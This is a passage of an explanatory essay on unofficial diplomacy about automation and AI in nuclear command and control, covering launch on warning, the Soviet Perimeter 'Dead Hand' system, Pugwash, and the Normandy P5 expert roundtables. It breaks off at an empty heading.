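# Track-two dialogue on the dangers of automated nuclear command and control

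## Nuclear command, automation and unofficial diplomacy

Track-two dialogue is discussion between experts and former officials of rival countries who do not speak for their governments. Since the Cold War, some of these meetings have addressed the secretive subject of automated systems that warn of a nuclear attack, advise leaders on how to respond, and carry their orders to missiles, submarines and bombers. The basic worry is that a machine may report an attack that is not happening, or mislead people more subtly, when a leader has only minutes to decide. Artificial intelligence adds to this worry because it can do work in these systems that earlier software could not, and because people often cannot reconstruct how it reached its answer.

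Some of the meetings took place in third countries, on the theory that rivals talk more freely on neutral ground. Whether the location made any difference is an open question, and answering it requires background on how a nuclear order comes about and what unofficial diplomacy is.

### Authority and the systems that serve it

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links through which a leader exercises that authority. The U.S. Department of Defense makes much the same distinction in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, where the authority is the president's and NC3 includes personnel, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls command and control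 the ways and NC3 the means.

A government can replace half the computers in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system without changing who holds authority. It can then truthfully say that the president decides as before, even though the new computers may have substantially changed what the president knows when deciding.

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. The system has to satisfy an "always/never" rule, which means that the forces must always be able to carry out a president's order and that no weapon may ever go off by accident or without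 such an order. Automation is contentious because making a launch quicker and surer helps meet the "always" requirement but makes the "never" requirement harder to meet.

Other countries' systems are more opaque, and even the terminology differs. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China, NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. American and Chinese experts discussing "AI in NC3" may therefore mean quite different things.

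### From sensor to launch

Computers have been part of this chain almost from the start. In the 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment linked early-warning systems to the centres that controlled interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles, over what Cortino and Murphy describe as one of the first computer networks. In the simplest automation, a programmer decides in advance which signals should trigger which response. In machine learning, the program works out its own criteria from examples. It can find patterns that no programmer thought of, but afterwards nobody may be able to say what the criteria were. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, applies machine learning to text and can summarise a thousand intelligence reports in a page.

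Missile warning begins when infrared satellites detect the exhaust plume of a rising missile, about one minute after launch according to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in mid-flight. A fixed rule might raise an alarm at any plume above a set brightness. A machine-learning system could compare the plume's path and timing with those of earlier launches, and might classify it sooner or more accurately. Test launches are plentiful, but there have been few nuclear crises and no large missile attack, and Su and colleagues report common concern about the shortage of training data.

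The next step is assessment. According to the Department of Defense, sensors report an event, staff and computers combine the reports with intelligence, and automated displays show the result while people confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, then judges whether North America is under attack. The system checks whether two sensors that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, report the same event. Human analysts also consider the international situation, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required.

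Machine learning could do much of this sorting and combining faster, and a language model could summarise the accompanying intelligence. But if one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in that model can corrupt both, so their agreement under the two-sensor rule is weaker evidence than it seems.

If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference call with the defense secretary and the country's top military officers, who describe the attack and the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the satchel carried near the president at all times reportedly contains prepared war plans, and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, can draw up an alternative if time permits. Decision support systems, software that gathers, sorts or interprets information for the person deciding, matter most at this stage. Chambers and colleagues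 wanted better tools for showing a president what is happening. A language model could now write the summary, compare the options and estimate their consequences, so this is also the stage where a leader would see AI output most directly.

The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can object, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A machine could in principle make this decision, but Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that US policy rules that out.

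The president confirms their identity by reading out codes from a card they carry at all times. Strategic Command then sends the order to silos, submarines and bombers as an emergency action message, which the crews verify before they launch (Brookings 2020). Fixed rules are enough to check a code, and it is hard to see what machine learning would improve. Congress nevertheless included a policy statement in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of orders from command authorities, or the principle that humans take positive action to carry them out. AI may have more to offer in targeting and guidance, which Su and colleagues list alongside warning and decision support as the main areas of discussion.

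Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Yet General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless NC3 is defined narrowly and the AI sits just outside it, which may well be the case. Dumbacher expects that most of the current American upgrades will only replace analogue equipment with digital equipment, with likely exceptions in nuclear planning, the merging of intelligence data, and early warning. Shanahan thinks AI is almost certain to enter neighbouring systems.

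### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. In that time, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, hold the conference call, transmit the order and carry out the mechanical steps of launching. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

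Plans to launch on warning exist because of missiles in silos. Bombers can take off and submarines can hide, but a missile in a silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is, so a president who waits may lose it. Chambers and colleagues add that a president who thinks the NC3 system is fragile, or who does not expect to survive, may want to send an order while it is still possible. They still think the pressure to launch quickly would be high only in a massive strike on American nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. Successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning while declining to rely on it. The president can also "ride out" the attack and respond with whatever survives.

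Critics want the United States to give up prompt launch. They argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information, and so could not start a war over a false alarm, several of which occurred during the Cold War. Defenders answer that a president is always free to wait, and that an enemy has less reason to attack if it cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. The dispute has limited bearing on automation, because a state that keeps the option of prompt launch needs a warning system fast enough to support it, whether or not any leader would ever use it.

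China appears to be building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. According to extracts that Erickson (2025) published from the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, Chinese satellites can detect an incoming missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes. The report also estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into silos to support what it calls early-warning counterstrike. These are American estimates of a secretive programme, but if they are roughly right, Chinese leaders are coming to face the same pressure to decide within minutes that American and Russian leaders have faced for decades.

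AI might ease that problem by detecting an attack sooner and leaving the leader more of the half hour, a possibility Su and colleagues take seriously. But they also say that a state afraid of missing a stealthy strike may rush to automate more of its warning system, including parts that have not been tested enough.

### In, on and out of the loop

Descriptions of automated systems usually place the human in, on or out of the "loop". With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person acts, so no missile would leave without a leader's command. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can stop it, so a launch would go ahead unless the leader cancelled it. With the human out of the loop, the system neither waits for consent nor allows anyone to intervene, so a sensor reading alone could set off a launch.

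No treaty defines these terms. Su and colleagues suggest that one country may equate "human control" with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop, and that states have yet to define which actions people must oversee. Cortino and Murphy point out that no legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends that commitment to the sensors and the briefing, whereas the US-Chinese statement of 2024 covers only human control over the decision itself.

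In a hypothetical case, everyone keeps the narrower promise not to delegate the launch decision to a machine. A learning system classifies a cluster of heat signals as missile launches, and correlation software finds radar tracks that seem to match. A language model summarises the intelligence for the conference call. Its summary includes three paragraphs on a rival's recent troop movements but omits the rival's announcement of a test. Advisers brief the president from this summary with seven minutes left to decide. The president has full legal authority to refuse to launch, but no independent way to learn that the attack is not real.

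Shanahan's main concern is close to this. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, is likely to get worse under stress and time pressure. A president who knows that a machine produced an estimate can at least ask about it. But Shanahan warns that if the AI is used much earlier in the intelligence process, the president may not know that it influenced the assessment. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Someone would have to track the machine's contribution through every office that handles the report, which would be hard because offices often rewrite each other's reports.

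### The three tracks and the neutral venue

Diplomats call talks between governments track one. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials take part in track 1.5 talks in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts, while no government takes part in track two. Both offer a private setting in which people can explore an idea without committing a state to it, though neither has the official weight of a negotiation. Unofficial talks sometimes lead to official negotiations, as with the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as track two and ended as track one.

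The boundary between official and unofficial diplomacy is not sharp. Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, describes participants ranging from people with no connection to official life, through non-officials very close to their governments, to serving officials "acting in their private capacity". A retired general who still briefs the defence ministry has no authority to negotiate but may know what the ministry would accept. A scholar at a state-run institute may have something close to instructions. These ties make a dialogue less independent but probably more useful, because a government is more likely to listen to someone it knows.

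A neutral venue is a meeting place, and usually a host, that belongs to none of the rival parties. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* says non-government organisations can "create neutral ground", which emphasises the convenor, the body that invites the participants and sets the agenda, more than the location. One can be neutral without the other. For example, a Swiss convenor could hold a meeting in Beijing, or an American one could hire a hotel in Geneva.

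Meeting in a third country has four expected benefits. People who cannot get a visa for a rival's capital, or whose employers would never approve the trip, may still reach Geneva or Singapore. A third country also removes the host's advantage, since neither side controls the schedule, fills the room with its own people or finds it easy to listen in. The meeting may be more private, because local journalists have less interest in the visitors. It may also be easier to deny, because a government can say that some of its citizens attended a conference abroad and that nothing more happened.

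Only access and host advantage clearly depend on geography. Privacy depends at least as much on a rule against quoting participants by name, which works anywhere. Deniability comes mainly from the participants' unofficial status, which they keep even in a rival's capital. Taking turns as host can also address the host's advantage. A useful meeting in Switzerland is therefore weak evidence that neutral ground helps. Better evidence would be a participant who could not otherwise have come, or a series of meetings that stalled when it moved to one side's territory.

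### The official forums and their limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the main treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which diplomats call the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The P5 discuss nuclear matters and their treaty obligations in an official forum called the P5 Process. India and Pakistan do not take part, so even a successful P5 discussion of automation would leave out South Asia.

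By 2024 observers were urging the five to take up AI in nuclear command there. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Lindsay Rand (2024) advised against rushing. Her chief worry was that a state might refuse to discuss command systems until it won concessions on some other weapon, much as Russia had already refused arms control talks on the ground that it could not separate them from the war in Ukraine. Definitions were another obstacle, since a group of government experts had failed for years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Rand preferred a separate forum that included technical specialists and started on narrow topics, such as satellite imagery for verifying agreements. She had a governmental forum in mind, but her reasoning applies fairly well to unofficial meetings, which can choose a narrow topic and have no treaty dispute to settle first.

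Secrecy makes agreement harder, because a government that explains what its machines do in NC3 also tells an enemy where to interfere. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments also like to keep their options open while a technology is young. It thinks people often overstate such obstacles, because militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. However, the general climate for arms control is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that spring ended without an agreed document.

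Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings describes in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. More than two years then passed without another official dialogue, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, although Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to begin a new one. In September the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. In November the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, whose account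 appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Unofficial contacts have continued alongside official ones. In August 2026 a China-US track 1.5 dialogue met in Beijing for the third time, with AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Unofficial meetings could hardly interfere with official ones during the long gap in official talks after Geneva, but now they can, and officials have disliked such interference before. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, recalls in his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he feared unofficial efforts would confuse other countries about where Washington stood. More than once he had his department tell a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with such an effort.

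## American, Soviet and Russian experts and the Perimeter launch system

### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had published a manifesto calling on scientists to assess the danger of nuclear weapons together. The organizers hoped that physicists from both blocs, who agreed on what the bombs would do, could also discuss how to control them. The participants came as individuals and talked in private, but the Soviet scientists were less independent because they needed official permission to attend.

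The first Pugwash conference met in Canada, which was not neutral because it belonged to NATO. Later conferences met in neutral Austria, but also in Moscow and Vermont. The conference whose influence is easiest to trace met in September 1962 in London, the capital of a nuclear-armed state.

Washington and Moscow were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions were the main difficulty because seismometers register earthquakes as well as explosions, and the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases. In London, the British scientists Edward Bullard and William Penney suggested automatic seismic stations that would run without staff. Penney had worked for the government as leader of Britain's atomic bomb project.

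The idea reached both leaders within weeks. In a letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) asked Kennedy whether he had noticed the suggestion made at Pugwash. Kennedy, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, agreed that it was worth developing. But he wanted more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, and he still wanted inspections, because the instruments could not establish the cause of some tremors. In January 1963 Khrushchev accepted new locations for two stations, as Kennedy had asked. They never agreed on inspections, and the treaty they concluded with Britain that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

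The letters support the claim that a proposal from an unofficial meeting entered the bargaining between heads of government. They don't establish that Pugwash helped bring about the 1963 treaty, as its admirers often say. The treaty needed no seismic stations because it left out the underground tests they would have detected, and Kennedy had already described the other three environments as an area of agreement. Years of such contact may have made agreement easier, but that is hard to test. The idea of placing instruments on a rival's territory survived. At a conference in Copenhagen in 1985, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let a foreign group set up seismometers around its main test site.

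### How Perimeter worked

By then Soviet engineers had found another use for seismic sensors, in a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union would launch its missiles in retaliation even if an American strike had killed its leaders.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described how little time Soviet leaders had to respond to an attack in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Colonel General*. Satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not treat it as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order then took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. The leaders therefore had more than ten minutes to decide, if they were alive, the communication links worked and the missiles had not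 come from a submarine much closer to Moscow.

The first detailed public account came from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles who had become a researcher at Brookings. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a chain with these steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio bunker south of Moscow. It contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it lets the bunker act on its own.
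2. Electronic devices at the bunker watch for two things: a break in communications with the General Staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both occur, the equipment forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites record the order and take off. They carry radios in place of warheads.
5. As they fly over the missile fields, for about 30 minutes, they broadcast the order and the nuclear missiles launch, without any action by local crews.

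As evidence, Blair cited an exercise on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site that relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan.

The first step, switching the system on, matters most for safety. An earthquake or a broken cable could not set off Perimeter in peacetime because the system would not be on. Korobushin gave this answer when an interviewer asked about earthquakes. The protection is weakest in a crisis, when someone would activate the system and communications are most likely to fail. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

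Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist who worked on Perimeter, thought that it made a mistaken launch less likely. He told Thompson (2009), a journalist writing in *Wired*, that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait. If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, they could switch it off. If the attack was real, retaliation would follow even if they died. Perimeter would have relieved some of the pressure to launch on warning, since it is much easier to confirm explosions on one's own soil than distant launches. This is a serious argument for the system, especially given the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. But it depends on the sensors being accurate, the people in the bunker judging correctly what has happened, and leaders remembering to switch the system off.

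### How automatic it was

The evidence is strongest for the command rockets. Witnesses who disagree about nearly everything else accept that the Soviet Union built them. There is also broad agreement that any automatic trigger would have stayed off until a crisis. The United States had a similar set of rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but a person had to push a button to launch them.

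It is much less clear whether the Soviet Union ever deployed such a trigger. Most of the testimony comes from interviews that John Hines, a researcher at the Pentagon contractor BDM, conducted in the last years of the Soviet Union and just after its collapse. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the interviews and pointed out their contradictions in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

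Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would launch the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser on the defence industry, gave a similar account. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010), a summary of Kataev's interview, describes two ways to launch the rockets. Commanders could fire them directly if an attack left no time for normal procedures, or they could unblock a set of sensors, which would fire the rockets on detecting a strike.

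Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted them in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and won approval from his director and from the party secretary for military industry. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it. Surikov said that Akhromeev's adviser Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed, talked him out of it.

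Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who wrote much of Soviet nuclear doctrine, also said that the military had considered a fully automatic system and rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. "Automation is automation," he said in the National Security Archive's *Series of five interviews*. Yet earlier in the same conversation he described a rocket that launched after seismic readings indicated a massive strike, then signalled the remaining weapons to fire. The recording is unclear where he seems to say whether anyone was still pursuing the idea.

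All of this testimony has weaknesses. Hines relied on notes of his conversations with Korobushin and Surikov. He met Korobushin in Kataev's office with Kataev taking part, so these two main witnesses for an automatic trigger were not fully independent of each other. The men were also recalling a secret programme years later, and some may have known only one part or one stage of it.

Yarynich's account could reconcile much of this, because in it the sensors and rockets work automatically but people decide whether to launch. After activation, the system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and then for working links to the General Staff. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down. If the links had failed, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. In an obituary of Yarynich in West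 Hawaii Today (2012), the journalist David Hoffman describes a handful of officers in a buried concrete sphere who might have had to decide whether to retaliate.

Blair had also mentioned a small team in 1993, but described its members as carrying out "certain mechanical procedures". Human involvement is only a formality unless the team can use its judgement and refuse to launch. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* notes that experts for years described Perimeter as fully automatic and that the question remains open. The semi-automatic version seems more likely because Yarynich worked on the system, although he also had some reason to present his work as a safeguard. Even in that version, the officers would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and the lack of communication from Moscow.

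### How the system became public

Yarynich had taken part in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis alert and was assigned in 1984 to make Perimeter work. The system went on combat duty the following year. In the early 1990s, when Russians still considered the subject dangerous to discuss, he cautiously shared details with Blair. Blair also spoke to other Russians who had designed or operated the system, and checked important points with American officials, before publishing his article in the *New York Times* on 8 October 1993. The *Independent* reported the next day that other specialists considered the claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

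This unofficial contact was looser than a Pugwash conference, with no convenor and no agreed statement at the end. It also did not depend on neutral ground. Hines's interviews are better documented, and those about Perimeter took place in Moscow. He had learned of Danilevich's position, however, from another Soviet general at a gathering in Cambridge, England.

Blair was not the first American to hear about the system. Korobushin and Surikov had both described it to Hines, whose study the Pentagon was paying for, before Blair's article appeared. But the Pentagon treated the study as classified, and the public did not see it until 2009, whereas the unofficial route led to publication. That route also had limits. Pugwash scientists had been meeting throughout the years in which Soviet engineers designed and tested Perimeter, but the public learned of the system only after the Soviet Union had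 collapsed.

Yarynich later gave a much fuller account under his own name in *C3*, which Blair's organisation, the Center for Defense Information, published in Washington in 2003. According to its library record, the book's goal is cooperation on command and control between official and independent experts in Russia, the United States and other countries, along with public discussion of the subject.

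### The argument for openness

Yarynich thought it was utterly stupid to keep the Dead Hand secret. A guarantee of retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The same point appears in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, whose line about the secret doomsday machine supplied the title for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

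He argued more broadly that Washington and Moscow could manage with far fewer warheads and take their missiles off alert if each were confident that the other's command system would survive an attack, because neither would then gain by striking first. Computer modelling at a General Staff think tank had convinced him that command systems were the most important and most vulnerable part of a nuclear force. A government that doubts whether its orders would survive an attack has reason to keep extra missiles and to launch them early.

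The security objection is that such openness would help an enemy to interfere, and Blair's article illustrates the problem. It gave the approximate location of the radio bunker, the type of antenna and the two conditions that the equipment was meant to detect. An attacker could use the location and antenna type to destroy the system before it transmitted, and a saboteur who knew the conditions might try to imitate them. According to Hoffman, officials on both sides could not imagine being open with each other about such matters.

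A government could try to escape this by announcing that a system exists and keeping its design secret. But such an announcement can easily be false. Danilevich said that Soviet leaders had publicly promised to answer even a single American nuclear weapon with everything they had, but that this was propaganda and they would in reality have met to discuss what to do. An adversary who suspects a bluff will want evidence, and the most convincing evidence often reveals weaknesses. A government could probably still reassure a rival without helping it find the antenna, for instance by explaining who can activate the system and whether a person must approve the launch.

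Secrecy also makes more sense if deterring the Americans was only part of the purpose. Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who would be less tempted to launch early if they knew that retaliation was certain. Perimeter could have this effect even if nobody abroad had heard of it. A secret system would not add to deterrence, but the Soviet Union could already deter an attack with forces that the United States knew about, such as submarines and mobile missiles.

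### After the disclosure

Blair had wanted his article to lead to changes on both sides. He pointed out that American commanders had long held authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which he called America's version of the doomsday machine. He urged the president to revoke any such authority, take nuclear forces off alert and separate warheads from missiles. The United States had reviewed its own safeguards between 1990 and 1992, before the article appeared.

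The larger changes did not come. Blair (1997) warned that Russia's early-warning and command systems were deteriorating, and that staff at the institute that designed missile controls had gone on strike for a day over unpaid wages. The United States and Russia argued for a decade about a joint centre for sharing early-warning data and never opened it. Barack Obama promised in his 2008 campaign to take missiles off launch-ready alert, but had not done so by the time Yarynich died in December 2012.

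Information about Perimeter spread slowly. Sixteen years after Blair's article, former senior officials from the State Department and the White House told Thompson that they had never heard of the system. Yarynich's book became freely available online only in 2015, when Dill (2015) announced in *C3* that her colleagues had digitised Blair's copy.

Unofficial experts did take up the subject. Yarynich contributed to 100 simulated nuclear wars which, according to People for Nuclear Disarmament, weakened the argument that taking missiles off alert would start a dangerous race to put them back on alert. In May 2012 he spoke about his work with Hallam, an Australian disarmament campaigner, at a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting in Vienna. The Nautilus Institute's later workshop report, *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, suggested that the people who run different countries' nuclear command systems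 cooperate, which is close to what Yarynich had wanted.

Russian officials eventually spoke about Perimeter too. The commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still operational. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

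## Experts from the five nuclear powers in Caen and Geneva, 2022 to 2024

The Normandy P5 Initiative brought together experts from China, France, Britain, the United States and Russia. Unlike the exchange of information between Blair and Yarynich, it had a convenor and an agenda. Its organisers held four in-person roundtables between 2022 and 2024, the first in Caen, France, and the rest in Geneva. The discussions began with nuclear risk in general and ended with AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

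### The organisers and their backers

The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank led by Sundeep Waslekar, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a foundation led by the Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger, ran the initiative. Neither comes from one of the five countries, though the Indian group is not a complete outsider, since India has nuclear weapons and a border dispute with China. The regional government of Normandy was a third convenor at the start.

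The initiative takes its name from the Normandy Manifesto for World Peace, which six public figures, four of them Nobel Peace laureates, issued in Caen in June 2019 (Waslekar, Greminger and colleagues, *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization*, 2022). The manifesto warned that people were gradually surrendering control of deadly weapons to machines. It also called for the phased elimination of all weapons of mass destruction, so the initiative had a disarmament purpose from the beginning.

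The main funders were the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a Californian charity. The Swiss foreign ministry and the Normandy region contributed occasionally. After the last roundtable, the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group produced a policy brief, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025).

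Geneva was useful even before anyone met there, because all five governments keep disarmament ambassadors in the city. The convenors consulted these diplomats, including Russia's Andrey Belousov, in June and August 2022, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022). Official dialogue among the five had broken down in February, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and all the diplomats wanted to revive it once conditions allowed. The convenors expected officials to return first to nuclear doctrine and older disputes and leave new technology for later, so they thought unofficial experts should take up AI in the meantime.

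In the Global Governance Forum's *Advancing Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2024), Waslekar called the initiative a track-two dialogue and wrote that the convenors regularly consulted the ambassadors to keep track one informed. The last roundtable included military officials, however, so it may have been closer to track 1.5.

### Caen, September 2022

The convenors planned the first roundtable for 2021 but postponed it twice, first because of the pandemic and then because of the war. It took place in Caen on 22 September 2022, with experts from China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022), the war had made it impossible to invite Russians, which suggests that the convenors did not ask any to attend.

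A Russian guest would have found the setting awkward in any case, because the region timed the meeting to coincide with its annual peace forum, where the French armed forces minister gave a speech and the region's president denounced Russian aggression. According to *Down with the Walls!* (2023), the Normandy Region's booklet about the forum, the aim of what it calls the "Normandy P4" was to promote the manifesto's ideas among opinion makers in the four countries. That is closer to persuasion than to open inquiry. Many of the participants were already disarmament advocates, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a defence ministry would accept.

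The discussion's key messages included reviving dialogue among the five, opening new channels of communication and developing a new framework for global security. The advice on AI was to keep a human in the loop and not to hand it important nuclear decisions. That would rule out software that orders a launch but leave room for AI in warning and briefing. In his keynote, Greminger had warned that AI was reducing the human role in the chain of command and that machines have no moral sense.

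Three months later Waslekar and colleagues described four ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war:

- By accident, if early-warning software misreads a signal, or if an enemy has corrupted the data it relies on, a technique called data poisoning.
- By misunderstanding, if one state sends out an unmanned underwater vehicle to gather data and another takes it for the start of an attack.
- Through a third party, such as a terrorist group that forges a video of an attack.
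- On purpose, if AI helps one state find the other's hidden missiles and it is tempted to destroy them first.

Waslekar and colleagues were less certain about NC3. They called the risk from AI there "ambiguous" and reported the opposing argument that more machine input might help, because human error contributed to most past close calls. They also wrote that experts disagreed about which dangers were immediate and which were science fiction. Their list of dangers extends well beyond NC3. A promise to keep humans in charge of launching would do nothing about forged videos, and it would do little to reassure a state that thinks its rival has found its missiles.

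### Geneva, March and December 2023

The second roundtable, on 16 and 17 March 2023, was the first with all five countries. The Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) describes it as a rare in-person meeting of experts from the five, supported by the Swiss foreign ministry. The experts discussed promises not to use nuclear weapons first, taking warheads off alert, advance notice of missile launches, and reliable channels of communication. On AI, they worried particularly that someone might manipulate an early-warning system. Beatrice Fihn, who had accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, was the guest at the opening dinner. She spoke about the illegality of nuclear weapons under a treaty that none of the five has joined.

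Russian experts took part six months after Caen, while the war continued. This is the initiative's best evidence that neutral ground matters, but it is weak. The convenors attributed the Russians' absence from Caen to the war, not the location, and if the roundtable had been held in Geneva that September, they might have been absent too. However, the convenors were already talking to Russia's ambassador in Geneva that summer.

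In July the convenors published ten "priorities for convergence", after 24 experts from the five countries had commented on a draft. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Measures* (2023), one was an agreement that a human in the loop should manage any use of AI in NC3. Another would ban data poisoning in early-warning systems and cyberattacks on NC3. The convenors also wanted common guidelines for giving leaders more time before a launch. They did not assume that experts, let alone governments, would readily accept these ideas.

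All five countries sent experts again from 11 to 13 December 2023. One session dealt with AI in NC3, though most of the recommendations concerned other matters, such as nuclear testing and security in space. The convenors' summary, *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023), lists the dangers the experts raised, including overconfidence in AI readings and several AI systems working against one another.

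The main proposal was a joint declaration by the five governments that a human would always remain in the loop for nuclear command, control and communications. The experts thought the declaration would reassure the public, and suggested that the UN Security Council could endorse it. Endorsement would have been a small extra step, because the same five governments hold the council's only vetoes.

The wording was difficult because NC3 includes satellites, radars and data links, and a promise to keep a human in the loop for all of it would restrict many systems that already run automatically. The Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) calls for a human in the loop of nuclear command, which could mean only the leader's decision. If so, governments could sign it without changing any equipment.

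The experts also wanted officials in the P5 Process to discuss AI, starting at the working level, and wanted a session on it at the next Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. They suggested that each government work out its own red lines by rehearsing how it would respond in particular scenarios. A government could do this privately, and might discover that its own ministries disagreed.

### Online, June 2024

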